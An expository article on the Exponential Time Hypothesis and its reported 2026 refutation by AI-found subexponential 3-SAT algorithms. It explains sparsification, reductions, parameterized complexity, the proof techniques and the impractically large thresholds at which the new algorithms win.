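# What the 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed in parameterized complexity and exact exponential algorithms

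## The hypothesis and the lower bounds that rested on it

Computational complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves NP-hard problems, which include basic tasks in scheduling, routing and graph coloring, in time polynomial in the input length, and the conjecture P ≠ NP implies that none exists. Researchers in two branches of the field accept this and ask how fast the best possible algorithm is. Those who study exact exponential algorithms measure running time as a function of a natural size of the input, such as the number of vertices of a graph. Those who study parameterized complexity also use a second number, such as the size of the solution.

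P ≠ NP gives little help with that question. *Lower bounds based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, by Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh, points out that it does not even exclude a running time of about n^(log n) for 3-SAT, the standard NP-hard problem, although such an algorithm would astonish everyone in the field. From 1999 on, researchers used a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), to derive hundreds of conditional lower bounds of the form "if ETH is true, no algorithm for this problem runs faster than a given bound." In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm, found by an AI model, that refutes ETH. The theorems are still correct as implications, but their premise is false.

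### Satisfiability and the two hypotheses

A Boolean variable is either true or false, and a literal is a variable x or its negation ¬x. A clause joins literals with "or," and a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) joins clauses with "and." A k-CNF is a CNF formula in which each clause has at most k literals. k-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a k-CNF makes every clause true, and 3-SAT is the case k = 3. Throughout, n is the number of variables and m the number of clauses. The formula (x or y or z) and (¬x or y or ¬z) has n = 3 and m = 2, and setting y to true satisfies it. m can be much larger than n, since there are on the order of n³ different three-literal clauses on n variables.

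Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. Monien and Speckenmeyer (1985) improved on this with a simple branching algorithm that picks a clause with three literals and considers three cases. Either the first literal is true, or the first is false and the second true, or the first two are false and the third true. These cases fix one, two and three variables, so the total number of cases T(n) satisfies T(n) ≤ T(n−1) + T(n−2) + T(n−3), which gives roughly 1.84^n. Later algorithms lowered the base much further. Kovacs-Deak (2021), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, lists a deterministic algorithm running in 1.3303^n and a randomized one in 1.308^n. For 100 variables, the randomized algorithm takes fewer than 10^12 steps, compared with about 10^30 for trying every assignment.

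All of these running times have the form 2^(cn) for a constant c, and the improvements only shrank c. ETH is the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) time. Impagliazzo and Paturi (2001), in *On the Complexity of k-SAT*, the journal version of their 1999 paper, define s_k as the infimum of all δ for which some algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^(δn) time. In this notation, ETH is the statement s_3 > 0.

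O(n) stands for a quantity that is at most a constant times n, and o(n) for one that eventually falls below every constant fraction of n, as n/log n does. Researchers call a running time of 2^(o(n)) subexponential. An algorithm running in 2^(n/1000) time would have been a major breakthrough but still consistent with ETH.

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is the conjecture that for every ε > 0 there is a clause width k for which k-SAT needs more than 2^((1−ε)n) time. Equivalently, s_k tends to 1 as k grows. Known algorithms for k-SAT fit this pattern. They take about 2^((1−c/k)n) time, so their advantage over exhaustive search shrinks as clauses get wider. SETH implies ETH, because if s_3 were 0, every s_k would be 0 and so would their limit. The algorithms that refuted ETH therefore refuted SETH too.

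In the 27 years between ETH's proposal and its refutation, the evidence for it was mostly that researchers had tried to find subexponential algorithms for many different problems and failed. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane (2001), in *Which Problems Have Strongly Exponential Complexity?*, proved that a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT exists if and only if one exists for every problem in a large class called SNP. Roughly, these are the problems whose solutions can be verified by checking a fixed number of elements at a time, such as coloring a graph with three colors so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color. Decades of separate work on coloring, independent sets and satisfiability therefore all counted as evidence for the same hypothesis. Impagliazzo and Paturi modestly called the equivalences "at least intuitive evidence" that no subexponential algorithm exists. The equivalences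 also made the hypothesis fragile, since a subexponential algorithm for any one of these problems would yield one for all of them.

Researchers also trusted ETH because it was useful. Paturi (2018) devoted part of his lecture *Genesis of ETH and SETH* to the "explanatory value" of each hypothesis, meaning that one assumption explained why progress had stalled on a long list of problems. This is a reason to adopt a working hypothesis, but it adds little independent evidence that the hypothesis is true, because the stalled progress was the original evidence.

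Lokshtanov and his coauthors warned that ETH, and especially SETH, was not universally accepted. They reported that Pătraşcu and Williams did not believe SETH, even though they had derived a well-known lower bound from it. By January 2026, Nederlof (2026) could describe SETH as "by now a well-accepted hypothesis" in *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"*. The same survey notes that in the 1950s and 1960s the Soviet mathematician Yablonski wrongly claimed to have proved that exhaustive search is sometimes unavoidable.

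### The sparsification lemma

To prove a lower bound for another problem from ETH, one needs a reduction, which is an efficient procedure that turns a 3-CNF formula into an instance of that problem with the same yes-or-no answer. A fast algorithm for that problem then yields a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, provided the instance is not too large. ETH bounds running time in terms of the number of variables n, but a typical reduction builds a small structure for each variable and each of the m clauses, so the instance has size proportional to s = n + m. When m is as large as n³, even a very fast algorithm for the other problem could take longer on that instance than trying all 2^n assignments.

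Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane removed this obstacle with the sparsification lemma. For every k and every ε > 0, there is a constant C such that any k-CNF formula F on n variables is equivalent to an "or" of at most 2^(εn) k-CNF formulas on the same variables, each with at most Cn clauses. F is therefore satisfiable exactly when some formula on the list is. An algorithm produces the list in 2^(εn) time, up to a polynomial factor. C does not depend on n, but it grows as ε shrinks, so a tighter bound on the length of the list allows more clauses in each formula.

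The idea behind the proof is easiest to see in a version for graphs that Nederlof presents. Suppose we want a set of vertices that touches every edge, and some vertex v has at least d neighbors. Either v is in the set, or all of its neighbors are. The first choice removes one vertex and the second removes at least d, so the number of branches satisfies T(n) ≤ T(n−1) + T(n−d). When d is a large constant, the second choice can occur at most n/d times on any path of decisions, and T(n) stays below 2^(εn). The branching stops once no vertex has d or more neighbors, and the remaining graph then has fewer than dn edges. For formulas, the algorithm looks for many clauses of equal length that share some literals. It then branches on whether one of the shared literals is true or the rest of every one of those clauses must be true. Both branches replace long clauses with shorter ones.

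Consequently, 3-SAT has a 2^(o(n)) algorithm if and only if it has a 2^(o(n+m)) algorithm. One direction is trivial. To prove the other, one sparsifies the formula and runs the 2^(o(n+m)) algorithm on every formula in the resulting list. Each has only O(n) clauses, so each run takes 2^(o(n)) time, and the length of the list contributes a factor of 2^(εn) for arbitrarily small ε. Hardness in n therefore implies hardness in n + m, the quantity that reductions preserve. Cygan, Dell and colleagues (2012) credited the lemma with making ETH "a robust hypothesis." They also noted that no comparable lemma exists for CNF formulas with clauses of unlimited width, which is why SETH refers to k-CNF formulas for each fixed k.

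### A worked example: Vertex Cover

A vertex cover of a graph is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. The Vertex Cover problem asks whether a graph has a vertex cover of at most a given size. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. A set of vertices is a vertex cover if and only if the remaining vertices form an independent set, so a graph with N vertices has an independent set of size j exactly when it has a vertex cover of size N − j.

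The textbook reduction from 3-SAT, which Impagliazzo and his coauthors use, turns each of the formula's m clauses into a triangle with one vertex per literal. It then adds an edge between any two vertices whose literals contradict each other, such as x in one clause and ¬x in another. An independent set can contain at most one vertex of each triangle, so it has at most m vertices. If it has exactly m, it selects one literal from every clause and never selects both a variable and its negation, so making the selected literals true satisfies the formula. Conversely, a satisfying assignment makes at least one literal true in each clause, and choosing one such literal per clause gives an independent set of m vertices.

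The graph has 3m vertices, so the formula is satisfiable exactly when the graph has a vertex cover of size 3m − m = 2m. For the two-clause formula above, the six vertices form two triangles, with one more edge between x and ¬x and another between z and ¬z. The two vertices labeled y are independent, so the other four form a vertex cover. A formula of size s = n + m becomes a graph with at most 3s vertices, which is O(s).

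Suppose an algorithm solves Vertex Cover on N vertices in 2^(o(N)) time, and let c be the constant in ETH. We derive a contradiction in four steps.

1. Apply the sparsification lemma with ε = c/3. This gives at most 2^(cn/3) formulas with at most Cn clauses each.
2. Turn each formula into a graph. Each graph has N ≤ 3Cn vertices.
3. Run the supposed algorithm on each graph. Since o(N) eventually falls below any constant fraction of N, it falls below cN/(9C), so each run takes at most 2^(cn/3) time.
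4. Multiply the number of formulas by the time for each. The total is 2^(2cn/3) times a polynomial, which is less than 2^(cn) for large n.

ETH rules this out, so under ETH Vertex Cover has no 2^(o(N))-time algorithm. Without the first step, the graph could have around n³ vertices, and the same argument would exclude only 2^(o(N^(1/3)))-time algorithms. Likewise, a reduction that squares the size of the formula, as the usual reductions to planar graphs do, gives a bound with √N in place of N.

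### Parameters, FPT, W[1] and treewidth

The number of vertices is often a poor guide to how hard an instance is. Parameterized complexity also measures running time in terms of a second number attached to the input, called a parameter. For Vertex Cover, the natural parameter is the maximum allowed size k of the cover. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses this problem to illustrate the basic technique. The algorithm picks an edge that the current set does not cover and tries adding each of its two ends, since at least one must be in the cover. It stops after k additions, so there are at most 2^k cases and the total time is 2^k·n^(O(1)), where n is now the number of vertices and n^(O(1)) is a polynomial. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are at most 1,024 cases.

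A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if some algorithm solves it in f(k) times a fixed polynomial in the input length, where k is the parameter and f is a computable function. Vertex Cover is FPT, but Clique, which asks for k mutually adjacent vertices, does not seem to be. Checking every set of k vertices in an n-vertex graph takes n^(O(k)) time, which is too slow for an FPT algorithm because the exponent of n grows with k. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are more than 10^23 sets to check.

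W[1] is the class of parameterized problems that reduce to Clique, and researchers conjecture that FPT ≠ W[1], much as they conjecture that P ≠ NP. A reduction between parameterized problems must bound the new parameter by a function of the old one. Marx (2014) explains why in *Lower bounds for parameterized problems*, using Independent Set and Vertex Cover. A graph with n vertices has an independent set of size k exactly when it has a vertex cover of size n − k. Because the new parameter depends on n, the FPT algorithm for Vertex Cover does not give one for Independent Set. Swapping edges and non-edges turns an independent set of size k into a clique of size k. This is a valid parameterized reduction because k stays the same, so Independent Set is in W[1].

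Other parameters describe the shape of the input. Treewidth measures how close a graph is to a tree. To compute it, one covers the graph with overlapping groups of vertices, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. Both ends of every edge must appear together in some bag, and the bags containing any given vertex must be connected in the tree. The width of the arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width achievable. The path a–b–c–d can be covered by the bags {a,b}, {b,c} and {c,d}, so its treewidth is 1, like that of every tree with at least one edge. Adding an edge from d to a makes a cycle, which needs a bag of three vertices. The bags {a,b,c} and {a,c,d} suffice, so the treewidth is 2. Pathwidth is the same measure with the bags arranged in a path.

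Small treewidth helps because an algorithm can work through the bags one at a time and store only information about the current one. For Independent Set on a graph of treewidth t, the algorithm needs a table with one entry for each subset of a bag, which is at most 2^(t+1) entries, and it runs in 2^t·n^(O(1)) time.

### Why researchers wanted tight bounds

Once a problem has an algorithm running in 2^k·n^(O(1)) time, the next question is whether 1.5^k or 2^(√k) is possible. Nederlof describes the end goal as an algorithm together with a proof that no algorithm is substantially faster, which makes the bound tight. Marx (2022), in *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction*, likewise describes the ideal as showing that the best known algorithms "are essentially optimal and cannot be improved further." ETH and SETH made such proofs possible for a wide range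 of problems. The table shows some of the matching bounds that Lokshtanov and his coauthors collected, leaving out polynomial factors.

| Problem | Known algorithm | Excluded running time | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex Cover on n vertices | 2^(O(n)) | 2^(o(n)) | ETH |
| Hamiltonian Cycle (a round trip through every vertex) on planar graphs with n vertices | 2^(O(√n)) | 2^(o(√n)) | ETH |
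| Clique of k vertices among n | n^(O(k)) | f(k)·n^(o(k)) | ETH |
| Chromatic Number (fewest colors) at treewidth t | 2^(O(t log t)) | 2^(o(t log t)) | ETH |
| Independent Set at treewidth t | 2^t | (2−ε)^t | SETH |

The lower bounds from ETH and SETH differed in precision. ETH fixed the order of growth of the exponent but could not separate 1.9^n from 1.2^n. Only SETH could show that the base 2 in 2^t was optimal. SETH also gave lower bounds for problems with polynomial-time algorithms, where ETH gave no comparable bounds. For example, the orthogonal vectors problem asks whether two vectors in a list of n have inner product zero. SETH ruled out solving it in n^(2−ε) time for any ε > 0 once the dimension grows faster than log n.

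Beating a tight bound would have required a better satisfiability algorithm, so Lokshtanov and his coauthors advised anyone hoping to do so to work on satisfiability directly rather than rely on tricks specific to the problem. Their advice has held up well, since the breakthrough did come from satisfiability.

### What follows when the premise is false

Because ETH is false, a proof that ETH implies one of these lower bounds shows neither that the bound holds nor that it fails. Lance Fortnow made this point two days after the first announcement, writing in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the failure of ETH and SETH "doesn't mean their implications are false." For example, a reduction from 3-SAT to Vertex Cover turns fast algorithms for Vertex Cover into fast algorithms for 3-SAT, but not the reverse. Getting a fast algorithm for Vertex Cover takes a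 reduction from Vertex Cover to 3-SAT or a new algorithm. Each bound therefore needs to be examined separately, and there are three possible outcomes.

A lower bound that rested on the hypothesis may now be false because a faster algorithm exists. The Vertex Cover bound derived above is false for this reason. Impagliazzo and his coauthors proved in 2001 that Vertex Cover also reduces to satisfiability, with few enough variables that a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT gives one for Vertex Cover.

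A lower bound may be unsupported, meaning that the old proof no longer gives a reason to believe it but no known algorithm beats it. Fortnow's example is the Traveling Salesman Problem, whose best known algorithm still takes about 2^n time for n cities, because translating the problem into 3-SAT requires too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) identifies the same obstacle for a group of graph problems whose solutions must be connected. A natural way to express connectivity in a formula is to assign each vertex a parent in a tree, but this takes on the order of n log n variables, and the new algorithms do not save enough time to make up for the extra factor of log n. An unsupported bound may well be true, but a better encoding could still show that it is false.

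Finally, researchers may have restored the bound under another assumption. The reductions are still valid and can start from a different conjecture about satisfiability or from one about Clique. Molter, for instance, recovers bounds for several treewidth problems from FPT ≠ W[1], which ETH implied but which can hold without it. Any restored bound is still conditional, and a later algorithm could refute its new premise too. Only an unconditional lower bound would avoid this risk, and *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes such bounds, for general models of computation, as far beyond current techniques.

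Restoring a lower bound often means weakening it, so whether a bound survives depends on its exact wording. The claim that Vertex Cover has no 2^(o(n)) algorithm is false, but the slightly weaker claim that it has no algorithm running in 2^(n^0.99) time is consistent with everything known. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) derive the weaker claim from the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1990 that the new algorithms leave open.

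## What the October 2026 algorithms prove

Anthropic and OpenAI reached the same result at almost the same time. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude research model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October 2026 without human input, producing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's preprint, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, is dated 17 October. OpenAI revised it on 25 October and announced it on 26 October, and Anthropic released its paper later that day.

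OpenAI described its new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" in its announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and asked outside experts to organize groups to study them. For ETH, the experts are Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams.

Both companies also formalized their proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a small program can check every step. After such a check, people mainly need to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien examined OpenAI's statement the day after the announcement and concluded, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that it expresses the intended result correctly, though with a slightly weaker bound than the printed theorem. The weaker bound is still subexponential, so it also refutes ETH.

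Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) objects that Anthropic used AI models to write its Lean proof, review it and compare it with the printed version. The printed text could therefore differ from the Lean proof in places, but this is a weak reason to doubt the refutation, since Lean checks a formal proof the same way whoever wrote it.

Shiva Kintali posted a simpler proof on the day of the announcement, and Ryan O'Donnell posted another within two days. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity, recommended starting with O'Donnell's and praised both for aiming at simplicity rather than the best bounds. Cook (2026) quotes Kintali's theorem in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. It states that for every fixed ε > 0, there is an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) time, up to a polynomial factor that depends on ε. This means that s_3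 = 0, which is the negation of ETH.

A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a new 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who describe it as elementary and self-contained. They used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and proof approaches, but credit the main ideas to themselves.

### The theorem and the hypotheses it refutes

OpenAI's algorithm solves #k-SAT, the problem of counting the satisfying assignments of a k-CNF formula. For every fixed k, it is a deterministic algorithm that uses polynomial space and, on a formula with n variables and m clauses, runs in time

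(n+m)^(O(1)) · 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)).

The constants hidden in both O(·) terms may depend on k. When the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n, the exponent improves to O(n/√log n). Anthropic's bounds have the same form but with explicit dependence on k. The exponent is O(k² n log log n/√log n) for n variables and O(km/√log m) for m clauses.

As n grows, log log n/√log n tends to zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every constant c > 0, which refutes ETH. The counting version of the hypothesis, #ETH, is also false. It holds that counting the satisfying assignments of a 3-CNF formula takes 2^(cn) time for some c > 0. An algorithm that counts satisfying assignments also decides whether there are any, so ETH implied #ETH, which made #ETH the safer conjecture. SETH fails by a wide margin, since it requires s_k to approach 1 as k grows, and s_k is 0 for every k.

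The restriction to fixed k matters because if k grows faster than (log n)^(1/4), the factor k² cancels the saving and Anthropic's bound becomes worse than 2^n. Therefore, neither theorem gives a faster algorithm for CNF formulas with clauses of unlimited width.

The saving is also small. For large n, n/√log n is far greater than n^0.99, so the algorithms are far slower than the 2^(n^0.99) running time that the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out. Computational Complexity points out that subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^(o(1))) time, because reductions to 3-SAT can add many variables.

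The consequences go beyond satisfiability and the graph problems, such as Vertex Cover, that reduce to it efficiently. Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that the result also speeds up the simulation of nondeterministic machines, which accept an input if any sequence of guesses leads to acceptance. Trying all the guesses of a nondeterministic multitape Turing machine that runs for T steps takes 2^(O(T)) time. A deterministic machine can now simulate it in 2^(O(T(log log T)³/√log T)) time.

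*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) also refutes the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis of Alman and Vassilevska Williams, a conjecture about satisfying as many clauses as possible. It shows that Anthropic's method can compute, in 2^(O(m/√log m)) time, how many assignments satisfy exactly j clauses for every j. The result does not extend to formulas with many clauses per variable, because the sparsification step preserves only the assignments that satisfy every clause.

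### How the proof works

OpenAI's paper contains two algorithms. The one in the main text reconstructs a polynomial from its values at a few points, and its exponent is O(n(log log n)²/√log n). The one in an appendix uses a different method to achieve the theorem's slightly better bound. Kintali's simplified proof follows the main text and has four steps, which he calls sparsification, bounded occurrences, spectral replacement and rational interpolation. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the main-text algorithm for readers without a background in the field.

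**Sparsification.** The algorithm first replaces the formula with a list of formulas that each have few clauses. For counting, each satisfying assignment of the original formula must satisfy exactly one formula on the list, so that the counts add up. The branching must therefore separate the case where at least one shared literal is true from the case where all of them are false.

Some applications cannot use this step. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) applies the new algorithms to a protocol in which a prover convinces a verifier that a count is correct. The protocol uses a fixed polynomial built from the original formula, so the prover cannot switch to sparser formulas with the same total count. The resulting bound is subexponential in n + m but not necessarily in n.

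**Bounded occurrences.** Next, the algorithm ensures that no variable occurs in more than three clauses. Suppose x occurs in five. The algorithm gives each of these clauses its own copy of x, named x₁ to x₅, and adds the clauses (¬x₁ or x₂), (¬x₂ or x₃), and so on around to (¬x₅ or x₁). If any copy is true, the next one must be too, so all five have the same value and the count does not change. Each copy now occurs in one original clause and two new ones. Since a sparse formula has only O(n) clauses, it still has O(n) variables after the copies are added.

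The algorithm then expresses the number of satisfying assignments as a sum. It represents true as 1 and false as 0, and gives each clause a score that is 1 when the clause is true and 0 otherwise. For example, the score of (x or ¬y or z) is 1 − (1−x)·y·(1−z). The product of all the scores is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other, so adding up this product over all 2^n assignments gives the count.

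This sum would be much easier to compute if the variables fell into separate groups with no clause linking them. With 100 variables in two groups of 50, one could count the satisfying assignments of each group and multiply the counts, trying 2·2^50 assignments instead of 2^100. Hard formulas do not split this way. In a random formula, many clauses contain variables from different groups, however one divides the variables.

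The algorithm gets around this by changing the sum, replacing a variable y in some clauses with a mixture such as (1−T)y + Tz, where T is a number it can choose. At T = 0 the mixture is y, and the sum is the count we want. At T = 1 the mixture is z, and the clause no longer depends on y. The sum is always a polynomial in T, so its values at other T give information about its value at 0, even though most of those values do not count anything.

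Dias and Lima give a small example, here with the variables renamed. The formula (x or y) and (y or z) has five satisfying assignments: the four in which y is true, and the one in which y is false and x and z are true. They replace y with (1−T)y + Tz in the second clause only, and the sum is then 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause becomes (z or z), so the variables separate into {x, y}, with three satisfying assignments, and {z}, with one, and the sum is 3·1 = 3. The slope is −2, so moving back from T = 1 to T = 0 raises the value from 3 to 5, the correct count.

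In a realistic formula, no single value of T removes every link between groups. The algorithm therefore lets clauses depend on other groups through a small number of summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true. It tries every combination of summary values, and fixing a combination makes the groups independent again.

**Interpolation.** The values at d + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree d, and fewer points are enough if one also knows the polynomial's derivatives there. Let R be the highest power of T in any mixture. Since each variable occurs in at most three clauses, the sum has degree at most 3nR. The algorithm uses only about log n/log log n values of T, so it needs many derivatives at each. These take a lot of computation because the groups separate at the chosen values but not near them. The algorithm computes them by inclusion–exclusion over sets of variables.

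At each value of T, the algorithm tries the assignments within each group, goes through the summary values, and computes derivatives. Smaller groups require more summaries, while using fewer summaries or fewer values of T requires more derivatives. OpenAI's construction balances the running times of these three parts by using about √log n/(log log n)² groups and setting R to about √log n. With r groups, each has at most 2n/r variables, so trying all of its assignments takes at most 2^(2n/r) steps. For the chosen number of groups, this exponent is of order n(log log n)²/√log n, and the exponents for the other two parts are of the same order or smaller.

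The four steps as described give this bound only for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable. For general 3-CNF formulas, sparsification and copying add enough variables to weaken the exponent to n(log log n)⁴/(log n)^(1/6), which is still subexponential and enough to refute ETH. OpenAI recovers the better exponent by replacing clauses with parity checks, equations that test whether the number of violated clauses in a short list is even.

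### Where the square root comes from

Anthropic's algorithm and the one in OpenAI's appendix both work with a tensor network, which is a collection of tables linked by shared indices. In Anthropic's version, as Majdoddin describes it, there are K tables, and every two of them share a string of bits. Each table assigns a number to every setting of the bits it shares with the others. The task is to multiply one entry from each table and add up these products over all settings of all the strings. For K = 3, this amounts to multiplying three matrices and adding up the diagonal of the result.

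The obvious method takes 2^S steps, where S is the total number of shared bits. Anthropic's algorithm rewrites the condition that two tables agree on their shared bits as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs. Each term can be evaluated quickly by combining the tables in an order that suits it. The algorithm then merges groups of tables and repeats the procedure on the smaller network.

Each additional level of this recursion squares the number of tables it can handle, which doubles log K, and divides the exponent per shared bit by √2. The total saving therefore grows like √log K, which produces the √log m in the bound. The bound for general formulas has an extra factor of log log n, which Majdoddin traces to sparsification. This factor is the logarithm of the number of clauses per variable in the sparsified formulas.

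### How large the input must be

An algorithm that is faster for all sufficiently large n may still be slower for every n that could arise in practice. Suppose the constant hidden in the exponent n log log n/√log n were 1 and the logarithms were base 2. At n = 2^16 (65,536 variables), √log n and log log n are both 4, so the exponent equals n and the bound is no better than trying every assignment. The exponent is about 0.66n at n = 2^100 and about 0.13n at n = 2^10000.

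The best 3-SAT algorithms known before October ran in 1.308^n time, which is about 2^(0.39n). Even with a constant of 1, the new bound is better only above roughly 2^550 variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80, or 2^266).

OpenAI's paper does not state the constants in its bounds. Dias and Lima tried several possible values and calculated how large n would have to be for the bounds to drop below 2^n. They used natural logarithms, as the paper does, and ignored polynomial factors.

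| Hidden constant | Variables needed, any number of clauses | Variables needed, bounded number of clauses per variable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^32 | 55 |
| 3 | 10^126 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 10^556 | 10^11 |
| 10 | 10^3517 | 10^43 |
| 50 | 10^181956 | 10^1086 |

Dias and Lima then extracted the constant from the proof in the appendix. For random 3-CNF formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable, a standard source of hard instances, it is about 600,000. For any formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the running time that the proof guarantees is worse than 2^n unless n + m exceeds 2^(10^9). Loose analysis explains little of the size of these numbers, since when Dias and Lima counted the cases that the algorithm enumerates in some small examples, the exponent came within 10 to 13 percent of the estimate behind their constant.

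Szeider asked how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every assignment. For the appendix algorithm, the threshold is 2^131071 variables and clauses combined. One of the proof's parameters is calculated by rounding log₂(n+m) up, dividing by 2^17, and rounding down. The parameter is zero until the rounded logarithm reaches 2^17 = 131,072, and until then the algorithm falls back on exhaustive search. The main-text algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables.

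Such sizes are less surprising given the main-text formula for the number of groups, √log n/(log log n)². With base-2 logarithms and no hidden constant, it reaches 1 only at n = 2^65536, and having one group means nothing has been split.

The threshold for the appendix algorithm could be higher still, because one of the paper's stated inequalities holds only when log₂(n+m) is at least 2^85. In a note, Tulsyan treats this as a condition the proof needs, while Majdoddin leaves it out and estimates that the algorithm overtakes the best known ones at about 2^(4.4·10^10) clauses when m = n.

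Anthropic's algorithm has lower thresholds, though they are still far too high for practical use. According to its paper, the bound in terms of clauses beats trying all assignments only above 2^8000 clauses. Majdoddin compared the algorithm with the best known ones instead. For counting the satisfying assignments of 3-CNF formulas with as many clauses as variables, he found a threshold of 2^33858 clauses, which he lowered to about 2^420 by tightening the construction. For 3-SAT in general, he estimates that the same kind of improvement lowers the threshold from 2^(2.2·10^12) variables to 2^(8.6·10^9).

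None of this affects the refutation, since ETH concerns n tending to infinity, but it does mean that nobody can use these algorithms to solve an actual formula faster. The same applies to other problems that reduce to counting. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) explains that simulating a quantum circuit on an ordinary computer reduces to #3-SAT and so becomes faster in principle, but concludes that quantum computers' prospects of outperforming ordinary ones have probably not changed much.

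### How far the methods can go

Better constants would lower these thresholds, but only to a limited extent. Majdoddin studied algorithms that arrange the tables in grids before merging them, a class that includes Anthropic's recursion. He proved that the exponent per shared bit in this class is at least 1/log₂ K. Anthropic's algorithm achieves only about 1/√log K, so there is room for improvement. But by his estimate, even an ideal algorithm of this kind could not beat the best known ones for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Refuting the Satisfiability Hypothesis would require a running time of 2^(n^(1−c)) for some constant c > 0. Savings that grow only as a power of log K cannot produce such a running time, so a refutation would require a method outside this class.

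Dias and Lima proved a different kind of limit for the basic form of the main-text algorithm, which has no parity checks. At one or more of the chosen values of T, this algorithm can remove only a limited number of links between groups. Removing a link requires a coefficient, such as 1−T, to change from 1 at T = 0 to 0 at the chosen value. The product of all these coefficients is a polynomial that equals 1 at T = 0. If too many coefficients were zero at every chosen value, the product and all the derivatives that the algorithm uses would also be zero there. Interpolation would then return 0 at T = 0 instead of the correct value, 1.

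The basic form therefore takes at least 2^(c√n) time, for some constant c > 0, on almost all random 3-CNF formulas with more than three clauses per variable. This is still far below the upper bound for the basic form on random formulas, which is 2^(O(n(log log n)²/√log n)). The basic form is also slow on some very easy inputs. For the formula (x₁ or ¬x₂) and (x₂ or ¬x₃) and so on, in which each clause links two consecutive variables, counting the satisfying assignments takes linear time, but the basic form needs at least 2^(cn^(1/3)) steps. These lower bounds do not apply to the parity-check version or the tensor-network algorithms.

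## Independent Set, Vertex Cover and other problems solved by exhaustive search

The new algorithms solve k-SAT on n variables in 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) time for each fixed k. They speed up another problem only if its instances can be written as formulas with few enough variables. If a graph problem takes about 2^n time by exhaustive search on n vertices, a formula with O(n) variables gives a 2^(o(n)) algorithm. With n log n variables, the exponent grows to about n·√log n·log log n, and exhaustive search is faster. The break-even point is near n√log n/log log n variables.

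### Subexponential reductions and the class SNP

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane defined a type of reduction that preserves subexponential running times, the subexponential reduction family (SERF). Let A and B be problems with parameters k and k′, such as the number of variables or vertices. In the definition that the lecture notes *Exponential Time Hypothesis* give, a SERF reduction from A to B consists of one algorithm for every ε > 0. The algorithm solves A with the help of a subroutine for B, under two conditions:

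1. It runs in 2^(εk) time, up to a polynomial factor, if each call to the subroutine counts as one step.
2. Every instance that it passes to the subroutine has parameter k′ = O(k) and length polynomial in the length of the original input.

Suppose B has a 2^(o(k′)) algorithm and we want to solve A in 2^(δk) time for some small δ. If we choose ε = δ/2, the reduction makes at most about 2^(δk/2) calls to B, each with k′ ≤ Ck for some constant C. For large k′, the o(k′) exponent is below δk′/(2C), which is at most δk/2. Each call therefore takes at most 2^(δk/2) time, and the total is 2^(δk). This works for every δ > 0, so A is subexponential too.

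The sparsification lemma is a SERF reduction from 3-SAT with parameter n to 3-SAT with parameter n + m. Getting algorithms for other problems from the refutation requires reductions from those problems to 3-SAT, whereas the lower bounds relied on reductions from 3-SAT to those problems.

Many such reductions come from the class SNP. An instance of an SNP problem is a finite structure, such as a set of vertices with an edge relation E. The answer is yes if there are relations S₁, …, S_p on its elements such that a fixed condition φ, which contains no quantifiers, holds for every choice of q elements:

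∃S₁ … ∃S_p ∀z₁ … ∀z_q φ(z₁, …, z_q).

The numbers p and q are fixed for the problem. For 3-Coloring, the relations are three sets of vertices, and φ requires that every vertex belongs to one of them and that no two adjacent vertices belong to the same one. This can be written as a Boolean formula with one variable for each possible member of each relation and a few clauses of bounded width for each choice of z₁, …, z_q. A set of vertices takes n variables, but a relation between pairs of vertices takes n².

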